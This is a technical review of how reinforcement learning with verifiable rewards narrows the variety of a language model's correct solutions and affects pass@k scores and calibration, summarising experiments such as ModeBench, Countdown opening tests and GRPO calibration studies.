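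In the example, settling for the runner-up loses almost no reward, only 0.003 at ε = 0.001. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that a rising reward can hide the disappearance of the best answer, but much weaker evidence that the disappearance will greatly reduce the reward. To make the loss visible, Huang and colleagues ran a modified version in which the runner-up's reward is only 0.8 and the best answer starts with probability 1/16. With a fixed KL penalty and a learning rate of 1, the average reward plateaued for a long time and first reached 0.99 at step 7,364.

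Sampling from the base model avoids this problem. In the original example, 16 samples contain the best answer 95% of the time, and a program that can score the samples can pick it.

### Why a fixed penalty fails and a moving one works

A KL penalty toward the base model ought to protect an answer that the base model gives one time in six. The difficulty is that it also protects the runner-up. With coefficient β, the best possible policy multiplies each base probability by e^(r/β), so the ratio of the best answer to the runner-up is

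½ × e^(3ε/β)

Success requires a ratio of at least 2, so β can be at most 3ε/ln 4, or about 0.022 for ε = 0.01. A penalty this weak does little to stop the best answer's probability from falling. Its resistance grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, and the softmax gradient multiplies that resistance by the answer's shrinking probability. A stronger penalty would preserve the best answer but stop the policy short of the target.

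Huang and colleagues get around this by moving the reference. They use a strong penalty, train for a number of steps, make the current policy the new reference, and repeat. If each round finds its best policy exactly, then after t rounds

π_t(y) is proportional to π_base(y) × e^(t r(y)/β)

This is the path of the exact natural gradient, and the best answer's probability never falls along it. With ε = 0.01 and β = 1, each round multiplies the ratio of the best answer's probability to the runner-up's by 1.03, so the ratio rises from 1/2 to 2 in about 46 rounds. A single fixed penalty with β = 0.022 has the same optimal policy as the one reached after those rounds. Ordinary gradients can lower the best answer's probability on the way to that policy, and the resets keep them closer to the natural gradient's path.

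No round is exact in practice, but Huang and colleagues prove that if each round is accurate enough, then on most prompts every policy along the way gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model does. In the modified example, the reward reached 0.99 in 2,911 steps with resets every 100 steps, and in 520 steps with resets every 10.

Resetting the reference more often isn't always better, though. The KL penalty has zero slope at the reference, so if we reset after every gradient step, the penalty never acts and the method becomes plain gradient ascent. This matters because, as Huang and colleagues note, many training recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch.

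Some recipes already reset their reference. ProRL, the long training run mentioned earlier, does so because a penalty toward a fixed reference could come to dominate training. The theory gives a second reason for resetting, but its guarantees for complete algorithms that count gradient steps cover only a softmax over fixed features, with each answer treated as a single unit. Coverage also counts all the best answers together, so a policy could keep perfect coverage of a coloring problem while giving only one of six correct colorings.

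It is less clear how far this applies to RLVR, because a reward of 0 or 1 rules out a second-best answer with a reward of 0.97. Graded rewards allow one, and a choice between approaches probably does too. If one method works 97% of the time and a less familiar one always works, their average rewards are 0.97 and 1. However, these success rates would change during training, and the theorem assumes that rewards stay fixed.

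### How the loss spreads to other problems

In all of these models, an answer loses probability because of updates on its own prompt. In a language model, updates on other prompts also change an answer's probability, even when its own prompt produces no update.

Suppose that approach A solves one problem and only approach B solves another, and that on the second problem the model tries B 2% of the time and A otherwise. Training on the first problem raises the log-odds of A over B by 2. If shared parameters carry the same change over to the second problem, B's probability there falls to 0.28%. The chance that a group of 16 attempts includes B drops from 28% to 4%, even though no attempt at the second problem has been rewarded or penalized. Because fewer groups now contain a success, training on the second problem has fewer chances to reinforce B and counteract further shifts toward A.

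Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, tested for such spread by treating a training run as a long series of samples. If each epoch draws 16 answers per question, ten epochs draw 160, and we can compare these with 160 answers from the base model. If questions didn't affect each other, training could never fall behind the base model. A question without a correct answer so far produces no reward gradient, so the model should still behave on it like the base model.

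Song and colleagues compared training with plain sampling from the base model, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on 7,500 easier mathematics questions and 3,840 harder ones. Training solved questions faster at first, but it later slowed and ended with fewer questions solved than sampling. It also produced fewer distinct answers, even on the questions it had not solved, an effect they call the transfer of diversity degradation.

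The count of solved questions is more convincing evidence than the average number of distinct answers. Training and sampling leave different questions unsolved, so the two averages cover different sets of questions, which may explain some of the gap. The narrowing was also far from complete. In batches of eight answers, models trained with GRPO still gave 4.8 distinct answers on unsolved questions, compared with 2.3 on solved ones.

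Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked at the individual updates. For a small learning rate η, training on answer y to problem x changes the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ by about

η × A × (g · g′)

where A is the advantage of y, and g and g′ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. If the gradients point in similar directions, reinforcing one answer helps the other. If they point in opposite directions, it hurts. Nguyen and colleagues call the harmful case negative interference.

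One study trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, the base model wrote four answers to each problem, and the study then tracked how each training update changed the probability of the correct ones. On average, the updates lowered that probability more and more as training went on. Average pass@1 rose throughout, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps.

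At the end of training, pass@1 was higher than the base model's in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but the share of problems solved within many attempts was lower in 10. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Minerva, a quantitative reasoning benchmark, pass@1 rose from 11.6% to 29.4% while pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. So changes to shared parameters improve first-attempt accuracy but make the model worse at problems that the base model solved only occasionally.

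I would put less weight on the probabilities themselves, because the probability of a particular text falls whenever the model changes its wording, even if it can still solve the problem just as well. Nguyen and colleagues report that interference between two checkpoints correlates strongly with the change in pass@128 between them, which helps, but the correlation can't show which caused the other.

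Their most concrete evidence is a change in how Qwen2.5-Math solves problems, which it does sometimes by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in words. On the training problems, reasoning in words was more accurate at the start, and the model moved almost entirely to that method during training. On Minerva, code had been more accurate, but the model switched to reasoning in words there too, and its performance dropped on the problems it used to solve with code. Separate urns for each prompt could not reproduce this result, in which the method that worked better on one set of problems displaced the more accurate method on another.

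The usual safeguards did little to stop this. GRPO's clipping acts only on answers in the current batch. When Nguyen and colleagues checked answers outside the batch against the same limits, the share that violated them grew steadily, while the share inside the batch stayed flat.

Fan and colleagues use what they call semantic coupling to explain why training on one problem should do more damage to problems that are more similar to it. They assume that an update on one problem affects a related problem in the same pattern but more weakly, and they bound how much the related problem's scores can change. On the related problem, an approach that appeared in the training group can get a larger boost than one that didn't. When this happens, normalization lowers the absent approach's probability, even if that approach is correct.

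In a small test, Fan and colleagues trained a model only on the class "Persian" and measured its accuracy on a held-out class, "Siamese". Accuracy on Siamese fell faster when the coupling between the classes was stronger. It also fell faster with larger groups, which suggests that drawing more rollouts may not solve the exploration problem. On language models, they report gains of about 2–3% across six mathematics benchmarks from two remedies, one that gives more weight to hard problems and one that steers sampling away from familiar answers. We can't tell from those gains how much of the original loss came from coupling and how much came from answers that the model never sampled.

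## How much solution diversity trained language models lose

In theory, how far training narrows a model's solutions depends on the starting policy, the learning rate and the rise in accuracy. To measure this narrowing in a real model, researchers need problems with several correct solutions and a reliable way to tell those solutions apart. d'Aliberti and colleagues built the ModeBench benchmark for this purpose, and the graph-coloring example comes from it.

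### Five tasks with countable solutions

ModeBench has five kinds of problem. For each one, a program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies its solution mode.

| Task | What the model writes | What makes a separate mode | Known modes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | The missing colors | A different coloring | 6 |
| Countdown | An expression that combines given numbers to reach a target | A different calculation, ignoring the order of sums and products | 5 |
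| Python factors | A one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | A different list of divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | A sequence of steps that solves an equation | A different sequence of intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | A different set of ingredients | 18 |

The counts are averages for the easiest of five difficulty levels, and some problems may have further solutions.

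The program can count modes without comparing wording, but researchers still have to choose what counts as a separate mode. In the Python task, for example, 2 and 41 could count as two solutions or as one, since they are two halves of the same factorization of 82. When d'Aliberti and colleagues counted such pairs as one solution, the gap between two training methods shrank from 0.43 distinct solutions per eight answers to 0.08 at one level, and from 0.42 to zero at another. Results on the other tasks depended less on the definition, so the Python results deserve less weight.

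### Before and after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, an algorithm that gives correct answers more weight on problems where they are rare. They ran each algorithm five times on each task, then measured mode diversity on 128 problems outside the training set. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task. Python showed the starkest change. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, it did so on as few as 22.

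Lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the loss of diversity, because Dr. GRPO increased the share of correct answers on every task. The test problems were new to the model, so it had learned preferences that carried over from one problem to another, rather than just memorizing one solution to each.

Mode diversity fell by about 99% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 51–65% in Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over the tasks where both measurements were possible. The larger Qwen model's learning rate started at half the smaller one's and then declined. Smaller steps weaken neutral drift, so these results don't establish that larger models are less prone to collapse.

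The smallest model collapsed completely in Python. At first, its eight answers to a problem contained 7.99 different texts on average. By the end of all five Dr. GRPO runs, it produced the same text every time for a given problem. Only 1.5% of its training groups contained both right and wrong answers, so it had almost no learning signal to move it out of that state.

Mode diversity can be measured only on problems with at least two correct answers, so the averages before and after training can cover different problems. To check whether this mattered, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new answers per problem in graph coloring and PantryPlan and compared only problems that had enough correct answers both before and after training. Diversity still fell in all 30 Dr. GRPO runs across the three models.

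### Frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven frontier models available in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the three easiest levels, these models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, with a mean mode diversity of 0.232. The most diverse model with under two billion parameters scored 0.570, although it answered only 27.3% of its questions.

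GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 128 third-level coloring problems on all eight attempts at each, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 distinct colorings on average. Two correct answers to the same problem matched 95.1% of the time. They would have matched about 19% of the time if the model had used all the valid colorings equally often.

Sampling more answers helped little. With 512 answers per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found 1.7 colorings on average at the third level. In Python it found 1.3 of about 355 solutions, and in MathIR about one of at least five. PantryPlan was the exception, where it found five to seven of 16 or 17 sets of ingredients.

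These measurements cover only finished models, with no comparison from before training. They show how concentrated the answers are, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which is only one of several training stages. A model that methodically tries the lowest-numbered color first would also keep giving the same coloring, whichever stage taught it that method.

The testing conditions explain some of the concentration. The standard MathIR prompt gives guidance on the order of operations. Without that guidance, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained about 0.87 more distinct solutions. Turning off explicit reasoning increased mode diversity from 0.15 to 0.36 in Grok 4.3 but reduced it from 0.23 to 0.15 in GPT-5.6 Sol.

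Different models also tend to settle on different solutions. In all 21 possible pairs of models, four answers from each model together contained more distinct solutions than eight answers from just one of the two did on average. This would be expected if early chance events decide which solution a model settles on, but differences in the models' data, size and training methods could also explain it.

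### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

A model that always gives the same valid coloring still solves the problem. Narrowing may also leave a model unable to solve some problems, but that is a separate question, and the debate about it has mostly concerned pass@k.

Yue and colleagues opened this dispute in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that RLVR improved pass@1, but that the base models scored higher on pass@k once k reached the hundreds. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 samples per problem, only 0–1% of problems were solved by the trained model but not the base model, according to the summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026). Yue and colleagues concluded that training made models more reliable at reasoning the base models could already do, but added no new reasoning.

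A model can lose much of its variety without solving fewer problems. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compares the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained directly by RLVR. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 37.9% to 51.0% and pass@64 rose only from 75.4% to 76.0%, but the share of answers with a distinct sequence of calculations fell from 78% to 44%.

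The training recipe also affects how much variety a model loses. Zhou and Li also tracked OLMo-3 7B, which had supervised and preference training before RLVR. During RLVR, pass@1 rose from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the share of distinct calculation sequences fell only from 79% to 76%. The two models differ in too many ways to identify why OLMo-3 lost so little variety, but its results show that RLVR doesn't always cause a large loss.

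### The overtraining argument

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. A single correct rollout in a group of eight suggests that the model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so further training on that problem can improve pass@1 but not pass@256. They call such updates overtraining with respect to pass@256 and estimate that 97% of the possible improvement in pass@256 lies in problems where all eight rollouts fail.

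They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs. The next table averages two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and Minerva.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Pass@1 barely changed after epoch 5, which supports stopping early. But pass@256 had fallen by 4.5 points by then, while pass@1 was rising quickly. Overtraining can therefore explain only about half of the drop in pass@256, unless the useful early updates also count as overtraining.

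Saturation also doesn't explain why pass@256 falls. On a single problem, pass@256 stays above 50% until the success rate per sample drops below 0.27%, and concentrating on one of several correct solutions doesn't lower that rate. So training must have eliminated nearly all correct answers to some problems, probably through updates on other problems.

Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that these losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves, between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. A group of eight sampled answers to such a problem often contains no correct one, so updates on other problems can make correct answers even rarer before training reinforces them. In a study of 3,000 problems, GRPO lost problems of this kind, as this account predicts.

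Yuan and colleagues tested their explanation by training on one group of problems at a time. Training only on problems where all eight rollouts failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the decline tended to grow with the success rate. Every rollout in the first case was wrong, so those updates could only make sampled wrong answers less likely. The gain therefore shows that a model can find more solutions when training discourages its usual mistakes, even if it is never rewarded for a correct answer.

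Early in ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. A pass@256 score can therefore fall even while the model gains some problems. Some of the apparent gains may be sampling noise. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so the problem can look newly solvable even if the success rate hasn't changed.

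### Evidence that training extends what a model can solve

A softmax gives every possible answer some probability, so no number of failed attempts proves that a base model cannot produce a solution. The practical test is whether a trained model needs only a few attempts to solve a problem that its base model fails to solve in very many.

The 2025 paper ProRL argued that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that its base model had failed on even with extensive sampling. It is hard to tell from such a result whether the solution methods were new or whether the base model had learned them from its original data and almost never used them.

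Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed this uncertainty by creating all the original training data. They trained a small model on single-step rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another might turn "bc" into "a", so that "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then used GRPO to train the model to reduce long strings to a single letter, rewarding it only when it gave the correct final letter in the required format.

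Step-by-step solutions to the harder problems didn't fit into the 256 tokens allowed. At each of the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 16 problems, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After training, the model reliably solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included neither level.

The model invented shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". It first became better at the single-step rules, and valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations. By the end, most of the multistep shortcuts it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. Here, reinforcing what already worked helped the model, because it could use a shortcut that earned rewards on one problem on others too.

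A simpler method, which trained the model to imitate only successful answers, improved faster at first but then leveled off. A successful answer can contain an invalid step that did no harm, and the model learns to imitate that step too. GRPO also learns from failures, so a step that appears more often in failed answers than in successful ones becomes less likely.

This is strong evidence that RLVR can train a model to combine familiar steps into procedures absent from the original training data. It is weaker evidence that the hardest problems were beyond the base model, because the token limit made them hard. With more tokens, the base model might have solved some of them one step at a time.

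Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, a model with ordinary pretraining, was trained to simplify logic circuits. After GRPO, the model found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. The shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on one type of circuit that had never required them in training.

Evidence from AI agents is less decisive. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that did better with two attempts after training than its base model did with sixteen. But the dispute is about what base models can solve in hundreds of attempts, and a better average doesn't show that the agent learned to solve any problem its base model couldn't. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent trained to use tools was tested on questions that called for them, with 64 attempts each.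 It gained five problems that it hadn't solved before training and lost one that it had. On mathematics, which it wasn't trained on, it gained three and lost three. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Short training runs on easy problems mostly seem to make existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose its most likely next token, and got right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but better formatting accounted for much more of the gain.

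### Lucky guesses and token limits

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so pass@k also counts lucky guesses as solutions. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly at random would have a 23% chance of answering an AIME problem correctly at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A trained model's pass@k could therefore fall because it guesses less, even if it has lost no ability to reason.

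The same objection applies to problems that only the trained model solves. Yang compared 20 released RLVR models with the models they were trained from, then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Only about five of these successes (3.5%) held up when Yang resampled the answers or read the reasoning.

Yang split each model's gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing more answers within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and "reach", which is solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and always got wrong. Reach subtracts the problems on which the trained model did worse in the same way. It added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics test sets.

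Token limits explained much more of the change in scores. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the total change came from models finishing more or fewer answers. On problems chosen because the trained models did better at the shorter limit, the starting models scored 44% and the trained ones 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. For ProRL v2, a successor to the original ProRL, the whole gain on physics at the token limit used in its training came from finishing more answers.

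These results give a low estimate of new abilities in released models, but they don't contradict the controlled experiments. All 20 models could already write long reasoning before RLVR, and at least 18 trained on little or no physics. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. The main physics set excluded problems that one base model never solved, which limits how much new ability the set could reveal, although Yang checked the result on 671 unfiltered problems.

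The evidence suggests that RLVR can produce procedures the base model almost never used, especially when training rewards useful combinations of familiar steps. In most released models, though, the gain comes mainly from doing familiar work more reliably or in fewer tokens.

### Are abandoned solutions erased or only unused?

In one school mathematics problem, Henry wanted to bake twice as many cookies as last year, but he baked 15 more than he meant to, dropped 5 and had 110 left. How many did he bake last year? One can work backward (110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, 100 / 2 = 50) or solve an equation. In Zhou and Li's comparison, Qwen2.5-7B worked backward in 10 of its 59 correct answers before RLVR training. After training, it never worked backward in 64 attempts, though it still solved the problem.

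The trained model may have lost the ability to carry out the backward method, or it may still be able to use the method but no longer start with it. To find out which, Zhou and Li used Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution. They grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the operation applied to it. For example, "4 ×" is one opening when the numbers are 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target is 24.

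Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, and drew 320 answers to each of 150 problems at several stages. Solution coverage is the share of a problem's valid solutions that appeared at least once among these answers.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

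Solution coverage fell by 67% between steps 50 and 275. The comparison starts at step 50 because the base model rarely wrote answers in the required format. Coverage had risen early in training, so the final model still covered slightly more solutions than the base model. A separate model trained with GRPO lost 43% of its coverage between its early and late checkpoints.

The model also lost solution diversity on problems it still solved. On 58 problems solved at both steps, pass@1 rose from 11.7% to 73.7% while solution coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%.

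Zhou and Li then gave the final model an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it finish the calculation. They chose up to two openings per problem, starting with those that led to the most solutions. The model produced a valid solution with the chosen opening 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% of the time when given the opening.

Part of that increase is automatic, because a model given the opening can't start differently. Random arithmetic after the same opening is a better comparison, and it would succeed about 7% of the time. The step-50 model completed the supplied openings 11.3% of the time, so it had become better at finishing from them even as its solutions became less varied.

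The probabilities of complete solutions show a similar pattern. Between steps 25 and 275, the log-probability of a listed solution's opening fell by 8.5 on average, and that of the rest fell by 3.1. This made the opening about 5,000 times less likely and the rest about 21 times less likely. Zhou and Li emphasize that the fall per token was 16 times as large in the opening, but because openings are short, they account for about three-quarters of the total fall.

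The final model was better at completing openings it no longer used if it had recently used them often. In 320 attempts, it never used 28 openings that had each begun at least 5% of its answers at step 50. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, it completed 52.9%, close to the 47.5% it completed at step 50. But on a broader set of 276 openings that the final model never used, it completed only 8.7%.

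The results also leave open whether every lost problem is recoverable. The final model failed on 33 problems that it had solved at step 50, and 2,048 attempts at each recovered none. For 32 of them, Zhou and Li added a workable opening to failed attempts, which led to a valid solution 22.7% of the time. A cue to retry that contained no arithmetic worked 11.7% of the time. On these problems, the model had stopped writing answers in a readable format, so some of the apparent loss of ability was a failure to present an answer.

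Training can keep a model from returning to an unused solution even when the model could recover it with outside help. Of 337 openings absent from 512 attempts by the final model, 336 were also absent from the next 512. Even at a probability of 0.6%, near the upper limit consistent with its absence from 512 attempts, an opening would appear in only about 9% of groups of 16 rollouts.

Asking the final model for a different method raised solution coverage by only 1.4 percentage points. The best of 20 sampling settings, which used a much higher temperature, reached 19.4% coverage, compared with 33.7% at step 50. It also lowered pass@1 to 23.8%. Blending in weights from the step-50 model recovered some coverage without reducing accuracy, but requires a checkpoint from before the model lost those solutions.

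## What narrowing does to calibration

When a model gives different answers to the same question, the disagreement is a sign that any one of them may be wrong. Training that makes the model settle on one answer removes this sign even if the answer is wrong, so it can damage calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

### Three readings of confidence

Researchers read a model's confidence in three ways:

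- Token probability is the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, often just the token that states the final answer.
- Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer.
- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes next to its answer, such as "80%".

A model's token probabilities, its agreement across repeated attempts, and its stated confidence can differ widely. For example, it might give the final token "B" a probability of 99.9%, reach B in only six of ten attempts, and write that it is 90% sure.

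Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort answers by confidence into bins, usually ten, and take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose 60 answers with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, and 40 answers with 50% confidence are right 50% of the time. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

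A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

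### When agreement stops warning of error

Suppose we sample a model many times on each of ten questions. On five of them, 80% of the samples give the most common answer, and that answer is right on four. On the other five, 60% give the most common answer, and it is right on three. Agreement is then perfectly calibrated, because it matches accuracy in both groups. Over all ten questions, agreement averages 70%, and the most common answer is right on seven.

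If training drives every question to its most common answer, agreement reaches 100%, but that answer is still right on only seven of the ten questions. The 30-point gap between agreement and accuracy is an ECE of 0.30. Training still improves pass@1, which rises from 50% to 70% if the correct answer never appeared on the other three questions.

Before training, a user who accepted only answers with at least 70% agreement would have kept five answers, four of them right. After training, the same user would accept all ten, including the three wrong ones. No other threshold works better, because right and wrong answers now have the same agreement, and further samples only repeat the first answer.

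A majority-vote reward directly pushes a model toward this state. Training with checked answers can do so too because, as Song and colleagues found, the loss of variety spreads to questions the model has not solved.

Before post-training, agreement among a model's sampled answers is often a good guide to their accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared agreement with accuracy in over 650 evaluations. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning, including models with under a billion parameters.

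One proposed explanation is that pretraining penalizes miscalibration. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer but is right only 60% of the time in such cases, it could predict text better by lowering that probability. It can learn this correction only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. A reward for correct answers does not include this penalty.

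Many of the post-trained models were overconfident, which is consistent with this explanation. But those models had gone through several stages of training, and the only comparison within a single model family tested direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, instead of RLVR. A version of Mistral-7B trained this way was much worse calibrated than the base model or a version with only supervised training. This comparison shows that post-training can harm calibration, but not that RLVR does.

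Narrowing can also improve calibration. When base models reasoned step by step on school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of samples gave it. Suppose the most common answer is right on 98% of questions and an average of 75% of samples give it. Taking that share as its confidence, the model is underconfident by 23 points. If every sample gave the most common answer, the model would be overconfident by only 2 points.

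### Sharper probabilities during training

In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with GRPO on general instructions and scored the responses with a learned reward model. First-token entropy fell steadily, and the responses became more alike in meaning and style. After one epoch, first-token entropy was 1.52 for high-reward data and 2.44 for low-reward data, so Tomihari attributes the fall mainly to high-reward responses.

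In Tomihari's explanation, the model represents different contexts in similar ways, so reinforcing a token in one context also raises its probability in others. The model mostly samples tokens it already favors, and rewarding them sharpens the distribution further. The experiment shows that the model grew more confident, but it doesn't establish whether the model became miscalibrated, because it didn't compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

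*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares calibration before and after training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five benchmarks, the paper's measure of overconfidence, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, though ordinary expected calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248 and accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%.

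These figures don't fit the published definitions, because a sum over some of the bins can't exceed the sum over all of them. They would make sense if the overconfidence measure averaged only over answers in overconfident bins. In that case, training reduced the total error but widened the gap where the model was too confident. The increase also depends on how confidence is measured. When Ma and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence, the overconfidence measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

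When a prompt has two correct answers, the objective allows any split of probability between them. This contradicts Ma and colleagues, who blame the objective on the grounds that every optimal policy puts all its probability on one answer. The harm to calibration comes from questions on which the model has become certain of a wrong answer, since certainty about a correct answer isn't a calibration error.

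### Why GRPO leaves token probabilities near 1

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with supervised training on three Qwen3 models. Both methods used the same 500 examples for each task, and confidence was the probability of the token that gives the decision. The smallest and largest models scored as follows on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

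| | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B ECE | 8B accuracy | 8B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.5% | 0.299 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised training | 68.6% | 0.074 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 83.8% | 0.148 |

GRPO can reinforce a less confident decision only if the model sometimes makes one. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question before training, and the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in about 95% to nearly 100% of them. GRPO therefore had almost no better-calibrated decisions to reinforce.

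They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different option on another question. In at least 92% of cases the model switched to that option, again with near certainty. The decision token simply extracts the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option and is weak evidence of whether the option is right.

This also weakens the comparison between the two training methods. The supervised models answered without reasoning, so all their uncertainty had to appear in the probability of the decision token. A reasoning model resolves most of its uncertainty earlier in the text, where it should show up as disagreement between separate attempts. Narrowing removes that disagreement, and the decision token's probability can't replace it as a measure of uncertainty.

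Yaldiz and colleagues added a term to GRPO that pushes the decision token toward equal probabilities whenever the decision is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the 1.7B model's ECE from 0.244 to 0.160 at the same accuracy.

### A reward that ignores confidence

Narrowing doesn't explain why a model states 99% confidence in answers that are right half the time. A model could always give the same answer to a question and still report a 50% chance that it is right, or give six different answers and report certainty in each.

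RLVR's reward is a separate cause of miscalibration. It doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so a confident mistake earns the same 0 as a hesitant one. Declining to answer also earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being right earns more on average.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs of evidence, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model couldn't always be sure of the answer. The ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on this task but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other question sets.

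The fall in ECE on HotpotQA is misleading. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, so average stated confidence must have risen from about 93% to 100%. The trained model stated full confidence in nearly every answer, and its AUROC was 0.50.

The same calculation helps interpret a result that seems to favor reasoning training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on factual questions that both attempted. The last row below shows the result, and the other rows come from the experiments above.

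| Comparison | Reading | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CommonsenseQA | Token probability | 67% → 74% | 0.30 → 0.24 | 97% → 98% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Stated | 46% → 57% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 90% → 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Stated | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other questions | Stated | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |
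| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, factual questions | Stated | 28% → 35% | 0.50 → 0.32 | 77% → 66% |

In the first four rows, confidence rose, and ECE fell only where accuracy rose more than confidence. DeepSeek-R1's ECE was lower than V3's by much more than its accuracy was higher. Its stated confidence was apparently lower too, although it left only 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for V3. This is the best evidence here that reasoning training can improve calibration, but R1's training also included supervised stages, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

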